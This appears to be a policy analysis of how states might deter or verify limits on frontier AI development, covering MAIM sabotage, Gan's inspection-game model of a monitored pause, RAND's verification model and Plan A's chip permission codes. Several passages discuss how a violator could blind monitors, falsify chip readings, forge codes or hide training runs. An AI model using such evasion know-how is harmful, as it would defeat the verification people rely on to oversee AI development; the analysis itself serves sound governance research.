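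Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's weakest part. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and even its developers often cannot predict how capable it will be or how much they can improve it after training. If rivals wait until AI systems are running the research, they may have almost no time left to act.

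Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, since in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. They point out that American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They concede that some lines, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague, and that states may need earlier lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence.

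The fact that rivals have left the power grid alone is weak evidence that threatening sabotage would deter covert training. They may have had other reasons to leave it alone, and everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a training run could stay hidden for months.

An agreed cap would settle much of this dispute, because states could count chips and operations instead of judging what a rival's model might do. MIRI suggests a similar remedy, which is to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. But a clear line also gives a violator more reason to hide what it is doing.

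Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. Under the MAIM proposal, a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, though Abecassis says this seems unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer only indirectly. They say that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, and that the resulting pressure would push states towards openness.

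Under a monitored cap, inspectors would be in place from the start, so the problem would arise only if the violator expelled or blinded them. The responder would then threaten sabotage to get its inspectors back, without knowing whether there was a training run to sabotage.

Jason Ross Arnold thinks poor visibility is MAIM's main weakness. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had required far less infrastructure than its American competitors' models. Developers may also spread their work over many sites, and governments may plant false information about it. Spying that reveals how far a rival has got can also help the spy catch up, so the rival may not tolerate it.

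Arnold warns that a state may miss a real project and lose its independence, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing programme for a bid for dominance and start a war. Each side also knows that the other might attack out of fear, which gives both a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, known escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger. Their argument is only partly convincing. States would fear each other's projects even without MAIM, but a false alarm does more damage if governments have already prepared an attack. Barnett and Scher are somewhat more hopeful because states can improve both their view of rivals' projects and their means of sabotage, though a violator can work to reduce both.

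### How much sabotage could achieve

Even a saboteur that finds the run in time may only delay it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would have a good chance of noticing tampering and could go back to a copy saved before the damage. Attacks on hardware also tend to be incomplete. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. Abecassis has taken part in war games about AI in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had yet to see it stop either.

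Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory and reaches a similar result. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In its equilibrium, the United States and China sabotage each other. MAIM is meant to work through the threat of sabotage alone, but in Root's model, as in the war games, sabotage becomes routine.

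Mazarr is just as doubtful about bombing. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

One quantitative model gives rough estimates of how long physical attacks could delay a country from developing a very advanced AI system. It assumes that such a system requires a certain amount of training, then projects each country's computing power and how quickly better software would reduce the computing power needed. It then removes part of a country's computing power and measures how much later that country reaches the training target. The simulated attacks hit existing data centres, chip factories or both, either once or repeatedly.

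Destroying data centres alone caused little delay, because the United States and China are adding chips so quickly that new ones soon make up for the loss of even 90% of the old. Attacks on chip factories caused far longer delays at their peak, but they worked best early on, before a government would have much evidence that the danger was real. Repeated attacks on new data centres worked better still, but with a much greater risk of prolonged war. The modeller's rough estimate of the delay was one to five years, and no attack in the final year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three.

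The target could recover some of that time by taking over the country's remaining chips and giving most of them to its leading developer. In one case this cancelled nearly all the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites, which the modeller thought would be extremely difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China. That is fewer than Mazarr's hundreds, but one site may contain several buildings and power connections that need separate strikes. The modeller concluded that bombing could delay AI development but not halt it indefinitely, and that analysts should study cyberattacks and other milder steps more closely.

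These estimates depend on the target pressing on almost regardless of the consequences, and on software improving very fast as AI takes over research. They also apply to countries openly building data centres. Under a cap, a violator would have a limited number of hidden chips and would struggle to replace them if other states tracked new ones from the factory. One successful attack might then end the covert run. But the violator would still have its registered data centres, and could expel the inspectors and resume training there. The responder would have to be ready for that before attacking the hidden site.

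Some forms of sabotage might work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American military might then be unwilling to trust the model. Unlike an attack on a data centre, this could reduce the violator's gain even after training had ended.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a determined state might carry on regardless. They say MAIM would still help, because that state would have to spend money and time protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. Their aim is more modest than MAIM's name suggests. They hope it can delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable that they can verify.

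Delay is less useful as a deterrent. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well try. In the worked game, if the violator's loss L is only 2 (some ruined hardware, say) instead of 10, the responder needs at least an 83% chance of finding a quiet run to deter it, up from 50%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the response would not stop at the project. They believe a state that anticipated the whole escalation ladder would stay out of the race. That makes the deterrent depend less on denial and more on punishment, which brings a greater risk of war.

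### The risk of escalation

A target can also try to deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that before crippling an American AI project, and might prefer American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In a comment on their article, a reader who otherwise defended MAIM called this "effective hardening" and thought it a plausible, though destabilising, way to escape the threat of sabotage.

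Ordinary hardening could push states towards more violent methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours mutual deterrence over a race, but warns that better security could eventually make AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile strikes.

The RAND authors charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is what is coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They concede that few governments yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and expect views to change as officials come to understand the stakes. There was some movement in that direction in August 2026, when CNAS recommended that the American government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from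 developing human-level AI.

Delaney estimates the probability of the whole sequence, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

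These are one analyst's guesses about an open race. The total would be lower for a covert run, because the responder might not find it in time. An agreed cap might raise it again, because a responder could more easily justify its attack by pointing to a broken promise. Delaney himself doubts that a MAIM regime could last without verification good enough to discourage a secret breakout.

### If the violator disables the saboteurs first

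Critics have come close to addressing the problem of a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney say nuclear deterrence works partly because a retaliatory force will very probably survive an attack. They think it unclear whether MAIM has an equivalent, because nobody knows what advanced AI could do to a country's defences. The reader who defended MAIM saw no reason why sabotaging a rival's AI project should stop the rival from sabotaging back. This is a fair point, since a state does not usually keep its hackers and missile crews in the data centre where it trains its models. But a violator could attack the hackers' networks or the command links directly.

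In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss such an attack. They argue that MAIM does not require a secure second strike because it does not depend on retaliation. But a saboteur that plans to act first must still be able to act when the time comes. The comparison with Iran obscures this because Iran could not disable American bombers and intelligence agencies beforehand. A violator closer in strength to the responder might be able to, at least for a while.

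The violator may only need to disable the responder's forces temporarily. Suppose a hidden run takes 180 days and the responder discovers it on day 120, leaving 60 days to stop it. If the violator then disables the responder's cyber units and command networks for 70 days, the responder's surviving capacity, *s*, is zero for those 60 days, and even a complete recovery comes too late. A submarine that lost contact with its commanders for 70 days could still retaliate afterwards, so in this respect MAIM needs more survivable forces than nuclear deterrence does.

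The secrecy of the run also limits the responder's options. To corrupt a training run, hackers usually need to get into the target's systems well in advance, which they cannot do at a site they have not found. With only weeks left, the responder might have to skip the lower steps of the escalation ladder and choose between missiles and doing nothing. If it does nothing, it may not get another chance. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could prevent later attacks and so block its rival's whole strategy.

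Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions, and that others could then justify stronger measures. They might extend this argument to a state that attacks another country's military networks, since the attack would leave little doubt about its intentions. But the victim could act on that knowledge only if it still had usable forces. If only its nuclear forces remained, MAIM would depend on the threat of nuclear retaliation after all, and the violator might well not believe that a country would carry out that threat over a training run.

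The possibility of a first strike also gives states reasons to act before anyone breaks the cap. A responder that expects to lose its means of sabotage has a reason to use them early, on weaker evidence, and a violator that knows this has a reason to strike even earlier. Arnold described this spiral in AI Frontiers, but here the saboteurs are an additional target. Root's models also became less stable when he added preemptive strikes.

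MAIM would be more stable if states protected their means of sabotage but deliberately left their AI projects exposed. This is hard to arrange because each state would have to accept that it could not strike its rival's cyber units and missiles, while its own data centres remained open to attack. A state that was thinking of cheating would have the most reason to refuse.

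## The case for a monitored agreement with a limited response

If two states have agreed to pause frontier AI development and one cheats, the other can respond by ending its own pause, without a military or cyber attack. It needs to know that its rival is cheating, but not where the hidden chips are. Resuming work in its own data centres isn't an act of war, so the threat to do so is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state.

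The case for a monitored agreement is that the threat of a rival restarting its own training can be enough to deter cheating, even though restarting does the violator no damage. If both states preferred the pause to a race, the violator loses the pause when its rival restarts, and it may also lose its secret lead before it can use it. This deterrent depends on somebody discovering the cheating in time.

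### Inspection games

The idea has a long history in the theory of inspection games, in which an inspector cannot check everything and the other player would like to break a rule without being caught. The inspector tries to check often enough that breaking the rule isn't worthwhile. The more a violator stands to lose if caught, the less often the inspector has to check. Game theorists worked on such problems for arms control in the 1960s, and *Compliance Quantified* (1996), by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, applies game theory to verifying agreements.

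Catching a violator too late is of little use. When American officials assessed in 1989 how to verify the START treaty, they counted judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as part of the job, along with collecting information. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, connects this response time to the price of monitoring.

### Four outcomes of a pause

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to pause work on making their AI systems more capable but continue safety research. At a review date, each decides whether to keep to the pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, and the country that kept to the pause finds out in time, it chooses whether to restart. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country.

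| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival never answers | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries advance | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth another 4, so

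payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (1 + 4 × share of control) − cost

For a pause that both countries keep, this gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, a country that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each.

All these inputs are illustrative. Gan says no evidence shows how much a government values survival or control, and does not estimate either.

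Some analysts dispute even the order of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* uses a similar prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing, then argues against it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when a pause serves a state's own interest, describes work by Katzke, Futerman and Young that treats the race as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state most prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that its rival will. Inspectors would then only have to reassure both sides, because neither would want to cheat if the other kept to the pause.

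A modest increase in the assumed risk would turn Gan's example into a trust dilemma. If a lone breakout had a 34% chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of 20%, it would be worth 2.5, the same as complying. At any higher risk, complying would be better. But a government planning a covert run has probably persuaded itself that it can control the result, so the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for testing an agreement.

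### Whether the responder would restart

Backward induction begins with the responder, which has just learned that its rival is cheating. Its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. Restarting wins back half of the control, and that half is worth 2. With a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the expected gain is 1.2. The extra development reduces the responder's payoff by 0.6, and the race raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which lowers the expected value of survival by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined losses of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

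The threat to respond stops being credible if a race is dangerous enough. If the chance of catastrophe from a lone breakout is still 20%, a responder would rather wait once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. The violator could then ignore the threat, and better monitoring would make no difference.

This problem appears when Gan replaces the risks in the table with the much higher ones from the scenario used in the rest of the model. In that scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both sides keep. A leader facing those odds would rather let its rival go ahead than race. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 28% of the time, the leader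 would restart at once, but the pause is worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

This is a problem for people who want a cap because they fear extinction. Barnett's argument that worried leaders would enforce a cap may hold for an attack on a data centre, which would reduce the danger they fear. Restarting training would increase that danger, so beyond a certain point, the more worried leaders are, the less believable their threat to restart becomes.

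### How much monitoring is enough

The violator decides next. It knows that the responder will restart if it finds out in time, which would leave the violator with 1.0. If the responder doesn't find out in time, the violator gets 3.2. Complying is worth 2.5, so the gamble is no better than complying if the chance of timely detection is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%

This is the rule q ≥ B/(B + L) from the worked game. B is the violator's gain over complying if nobody responds (0.7), and L is its loss if somebody does (1.5). Because the violator has more than twice as much to lose as to gain, about a one-in-three chance of a response is enough to deter it, compared with one in two in the worked game.

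The result depends heavily on how much governments value control. If full control were worth 8 instead of 4, complying would be worth 4.3, an unanswered breakout 6.4 and a race 2.2. The required chance of detection would rise to 50%.

Gan measures monitoring as the average number of findings per month, *m*, that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. Findings come at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is

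1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

To reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a secret programme. Inspectors this slow could still deter a violator, who has to consider the chance that they will find the programme early.

At this threshold, a calculating government no longer gains from cheating, but a violator that tried a breakout anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. The threshold therefore offers little protection against a government that has miscalculated or that values control more than its rivals thought. To hold the chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need 0.19 findings per month, six times the threshold rate.

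The countries in the example would not pay for that. Monitoring costs each of them 27 × *m*, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than a race. The most either will accept is therefore

1.5/27 ≈ 0.056 findings per month

At the threshold rate, each country gives up 0.86 and keeps 1.64, which is still better than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Even at the highest rate these countries would accept, the probability of detection within 12 months is about 49%, so a breakout at the start of the pause would have a slightly better than even chance of going undetected for that long.

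An agreement can fail even with adequate monitoring. If each country expects the other to advance, both do best by advancing, so racing remains an equilibrium. Monitoring makes a pause possible, but the countries must still expect each other to keep to it.

### Why the agreement has a clock

In this model, the response window closes when the follower catches up with the paused leader. That takes 12 months from the start of the pause, twice the follower's six-month lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. As it catches up, it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own research, which is much slower.

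The pause stops capability research, but both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after 12 months of honest compliance, and to 5.74 months after 24.

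As the window shrinks, inspectors have to make more findings per month to keep the same 32% chance, but the highest rate the countries will pay for doesn't change. The required rate reaches that maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9, the last point at which the agreement is supportable. Monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but paying for it would leave each country with 0.70, less than it would get from a race.

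Changing the assumptions moves this date a long way.

| Assumption | Last month the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| Original example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the game stops applying because the pause is nearly over |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
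| Follower has equal computing power but is six months behind | Never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The agreement is hardest to sustain between rivals of similar strength. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are also equal in capability, a secret programme is ahead from its first day, and the agreement can hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. The long window in the main example therefore depends on one country being clearly behind, which neither side may be willing to admit.

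The dates are also not forecasts, and nobody can tell from these numbers whether Plan A, a proposed five-year American and Chinese pause, would hold. They do show that the time to respond can run down even while everyone complies. The states could slow this by limiting how many chips each adds, which a cap like Barnett's might allow. They could also tighten their detection standard every year or schedule an earlier end to the pause.

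The model probably makes cheating look too effective by assuming that the follower can run its whole research programme in secret, with all the computing power it would normally use. In Gan's simpler version, where each country's own research moves at a constant speed, a follower using a tenth of that computing power would take about 20 months to catch up instead of 12. Research speed in that version grows with the square root of computing power, so a 90% cut in computing power slows research by less than 90%. But a smaller programme would also be harder to find, which could cancel the benefit of the extra time.

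The other assumption is that overtaking a paused leader is itself decisive. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, but the leader still wins the race to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower would have to exploit its temporary lead before then, for example by using its better models in a military crisis. If it could not, it would have much less reason to cheat.

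### Adding a first strike

The following calculations are original to this report. They extend Gan's model to include attacks on the monitors and the responder, but keep the same payoffs, so they are as hypothetical as Gan's.

Suppose the countries buy just enough monitoring at the start of the pause, and the violator quietly disables half of it as its secret programme begins. The chance of detection within 12 months falls from 32% to about 17%. Cheating is then worth

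3.2 − 0.174 × 2.2 ≈ 2.8

Complying is worth 2.5 to the violator, so it goes ahead if the strike would reduce its payoff by less than about 0.3. Blinding every monitor would raise the value of cheating to 3.2, only 0.7 more than complying. An open attack on a nuclear-armed rival would almost certainly reduce the violator's payoff by more than that. In this example, a valuable pause deters attacks on the monitors that would have serious consequences for the violator, but attacks with minor consequences remain attractive, such as falsifying chip readings or refusing visas to inspectors on a pretext.

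The countries could prepare by buying as much spare monitoring as they will pay for. The table shows how much monitoring a strike could then remove before cheating became worthwhile. It also shows how long an attack could delay the restart if it left the monitors untouched.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring a strike could remove | Delay the responder could absorb (months) |
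|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 43% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 33% | 3.4 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 3% | 0.2 |
| 24 | 5.74 | None | None |

These are upper limits, because a country that accepts the maximum burden is no better off than it would be in a race. Insuring against the loss of half the monitors is already too burdensome on the first day. By month 18 the agreement has almost no slack, and a small loss of data or a week's delay is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

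A finding is useful only if the responder can restart before the follower catches up. If restarting takes five months, inspectors have to find the secret programme within the first seven months. If it takes more than about 5.1 months, they would need more findings per month than the countries will pay for, and the agreement is unsupportable from the start. A violator could cause such a delay by wrecking power supplies or corrupting the responder's models. Some delay might also arise without an attack, because AI companies could lose researchers or commit their chips to customers during a long pause, and a government might take weeks to decide that the pause was over.

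Even so, a restart of the responder's own training is harder for the violator to prevent than sabotage. Sabotaging a hidden site takes specialised forces and a known target, whereas a restart uses the responder's many domestic companies and data centres. A 70-day disruption could protect a covert run from sabotage, but the responder could tolerate the same delay to a restart six months into the pause, though not at month 12.

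The same data centres do make an obvious target. An agreement would require each country to declare them and admit inspectors, so its rival would know where they were. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If openness also made a country easier to attack, it would accept less monitoring and time would run out sooner.

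A strike that does lasting damage also leaves the responder weaker when it returns to the race. The model assumes that each side gets half the control in a race. If damage to its data centres cut the responder's expected share below one third, it would get less than 0.6 by restarting and would do better to keep waiting, so detection would be useless to it. With a share between one third and one half, the responder would restart, but the violator would have less to fear, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to as much as 39%.

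Suppose next that the responder loses contact with its monitoring devices and does not know why. If it restarts and its rival was cheating, it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. If the rival was innocent, restarting destroys a pause worth 2.5 and both countries end up with 1.0. Waiting is therefore better unless the responder believes the chance of cheating is at least

1.5/(1.5 + 0.4) ≈ 79%

This is a high standard for a response that was supposed to be mild. The restart spares the violator's buildings and soldiers, but the responder loses most of what it valued in the agreement. A violator that keeps the cause of an outage in doubt could therefore delay the response, because the responder would hesitate to give up those benefits.

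The responder could instead restart only part of its programme whenever monitoring failed, and stop again once inspectors regained access. If this protected its position as effectively as a full restart would, but the loss from a false alarm were only 0.1, it would be worth doing at a 20% chance of cheating. Both countries would have to agree on the rule in advance, so that neither mistook a temporary restart for the end of the pause. They would also have to prevent either side from staging outages as an excuse to resume work.

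### When AGI seems close

States that distrust each other may never get to the point of deciding how much to monitor. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon (2026), starts with whether a state could prove its compliance at all. In the first stage of their model, each of two rivals decides how much oversight of its own AI industry to add beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. In the second, each rival chooses in every period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them develops AGI. Neither can directly see whether the other is complying.

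The first stage matters because a government that does not know what its own companies are training cannot show a rival that they are keeping to a limit. Sytsma and Moon therefore want governments to treat registers of computing power, licences, audits of data centres and incident reports as part of national security. Whether restraint is possible depends on the rival with more to lose from openness, much as the less willing country sets the limit on monitoring in Gan's model. So one state may gain by helping the other build oversight, through technical assistance or a shared monitoring platform. If each doubts that the other will open up, both may stay closed and miss an agreement they would have preferred.

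Domestic oversight gives weaker protection against a government that cheats, because the same government controls the registers and the auditors. It is more useful against a company that cheats without telling its government. It might also help an innocent state after an unexplained outage, since detailed records that the rival already trusted could show that the missing chips had been doing ordinary work and so prevent a mistaken restart.

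A state that expects to suffer from any catastrophe it causes has some reason not to cheat, even if nobody is watching. But a state that cheats to reach AGI first, and believes it can do so safely, will stop only if it expects to be caught and punished. RAND concludes that in that case, fear of catastrophe is no substitute for verification.

The main punishment for cheating in a repeated game is the loss of future cooperation. This punishment shrinks as AGI seems to come closer, because there is less future cooperation left to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating brings a one-time gain worth 3, the violator loses 1 for every later year without cooperation, and its rival is certain to find out. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the violator can expect nine more years of cooperation, so it would lose 9 to gain 3. At 25% a year, it can expect three more years, so the loss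 equals the gain. At 50%, it can expect only one, so it cheats. If detection were less certain, or the gain from reaching AGI first were larger, cheating would become worthwhile at a lower annual chance of AGI.

The clock in the RAND model depends on what the rivals believe about AGI, whereas the one in Gan's model runs because hidden programmes can draw on more chips. One research breakthrough could therefore move the RAND clock overnight. A cap that held back development would slow it. But a state that suspected its rival of a covert training run would also suspect that AGI was close, so it would lose faith in future punishment when it most needed the threat to work.

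Sytsma and Moon suggest that states create arrangements that make each state's treatment after AGI depend on how it behaved before. They want these in place early, while detection and ordinary punishment can still back them up. For example, an agreement might promise every compliant state a share of the economic benefits of AGI, whoever develops it, and withhold that share from any state that had cheated. Allied countries might commit in advance to refusing trade or recognition to a violator.

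Such penalties could still be imposed after the training run ends, which is an advantage against a first strike. Anyone who discovered the cheating a year later would be too late to sabotage the run, and probably too late to catch up, but the violator could still lose its share. Blinding the monitors for a few months would therefore only postpone the penalty. To escape it, the violator would have to hide the evidence permanently from every former employee and every intelligence service.

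Like other threats to withhold cooperation, these instruments would do little to deter a violator that expected total dominance. Compliant states would also be tempted to forgive a violator that had valuable technology to sell, because each could gain by doing so before the others did.

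## The case for holding each other's data centres hostage

A response that takes months to organise gives a violator time to disrupt it. Under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), rivals would prepare the response before anyone broke the agreement. Each would put its new AI data centres within easy reach of the other's forces and fill them with chips that stop working unless the other side keeps sending them permission to run.

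The proposal comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A" that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. By August, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the project's executive director, put the plan's chances at 18%, according to Lawfare.

### The deal behind the threat

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development when they are close to superintelligence, so that it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the agreement is enforced in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace all but an estimated 1.5% of existing chips and move the traced chips to data centres that both sides audit. Auditors at the factories check that new chips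 also go to these data centres.

AI research and serving customers happen in separate data centres. The customer data centres have slow connections between chips, which makes them very inefficient for training, and their traffic stays private. The research data centres publish logs of all their activity, so rival companies and foreign governments can see how each model is trained.

Plan A slows software development but lets the number of chips grow. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that plentiful computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. Hardware growth is also easier to reverse than software progress, because a state can destroy data centres but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm.

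The extra chips become dangerous if the agreement collapses, perhaps in a conflict over Taiwan. Rivals that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. MACD would destroy the data centres built since the deal, returning the rivals roughly to where they started. Each country would store as much computing power as it had before the deal, beyond its rival's reach.

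Kokotajlo describes two ways to make the new data centres easy to destroy, and would use both. American and Chinese chips would each need regular codes from the other country to keep working. In case somebody hacked this system, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites fairly easily, and he expects the owners would wreck their chips first. He thinks this is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

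Countries would have to agree to host the data centres. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario, quotes Kyle Corbitt's doubt that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if China had chosen Canada as a "soft target" for the Americans. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could volunteer. Hosts would gain money, and they would also gain some power over AI because they too could destroy the data centres on their soil.

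### What MACD changes in the worked game

The permission codes raise the responder's surviving capacity, *s*. A saboteur has to act to stop a training run, whereas a state that controls the codes only has to stop sending them. If the violator cripples the networks that carry the codes, it shuts down its own chips.

The codes also make the response faster. In the earlier example, a violator protected its run by disabling the responder's command networks for 70 days. If the violator's chips had needed a fresh code from those networks every day, the same attack would have ended the run within a day.

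A violator would therefore attack the lock, perhaps by forging or stealing codes or by secretly altering the chips. The two sides would also have to decide how long each code should last. If it lasted a day, a broken cable could shut down much of a country's AI industry, but if it lasted a month, a violator could keep computing for up to a month after its rival stopped sending codes.

MACD could punish a violator by destroying its declared data centres, but it could not stop a covert run on unregistered chips, which lack the lock and would keep working after the codes stopped. Kokotajlo is less worried about this case because he thinks a hidden project would be too small to catch up with the open ones for years. He argues that anyone who expects a small hidden cluster to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the large open projects to need only a few months. Plan A would keep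 the open projects advancing fast enough to stay ahead.

MACD offers more protection against a state that trains a forbidden model in its declared data centres and disguises what the chips are doing. Such a run would also be much faster, because the violator could use nearly all its computing power.

### How fast an intelligence explosion could be

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, broadly sympathises with Plan A but doubts that MACD would hold. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), he compares the growing stock of chips to flammable buildings in a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that superintelligence soon follows. More chips would make it spread faster.

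Davidson calculates from Plan A's figures that computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. He attributes to the Plan A team an estimate that each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo instead guessed that a tenfold increase would make progress about three times faster. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

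| Effect of ten times more computing power | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Three times faster | 41 days | 4.5 days |

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that computing power is not the only constraint. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, extra chips will not produce it sooner. To fit a year of progress into a day, researchers would have to get round almost every such delay at once. This is a strong objection to the 14-hour figure, though an explosion lasting several weeks would still leave little time to respond.

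A violator could also gain speed from banned algorithms. Under Plan A, companies may invent better algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A violator could adopt all the banned ones at once. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and know-how to start an explosion. The response window would shrink even while everyone complied, as in Gan's model, but here it could shrink to days.

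Davidson would rather ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let software improve slowly. That would leave much less computing power to destroy if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still leans towards more hardware, because he suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of the current kind are.

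### Detecting and destroying in time

If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it was only half finished, the violator could copy the new model's weights and its research just before losing the data centres, and begin the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. Davidson thinks it would be very hard to detect violations reliably when a state could tamper with the monitoring equipment or use millions of expert-level AIs to search it for weaknesses. He suggests that AIs everywhere should have safeguards against doing such work, but concedes that this is tricky because the people trying to strengthen the equipment would need to look for the same weaknesses.

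Kokotajlo answers by pointing to the published logs. With monthly audits, a company would know after each visit that it had a month to itself, whereas anyone could read the logs as they appeared. Plan A would also make a model's weights harder to copy. According to Alexander, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices.

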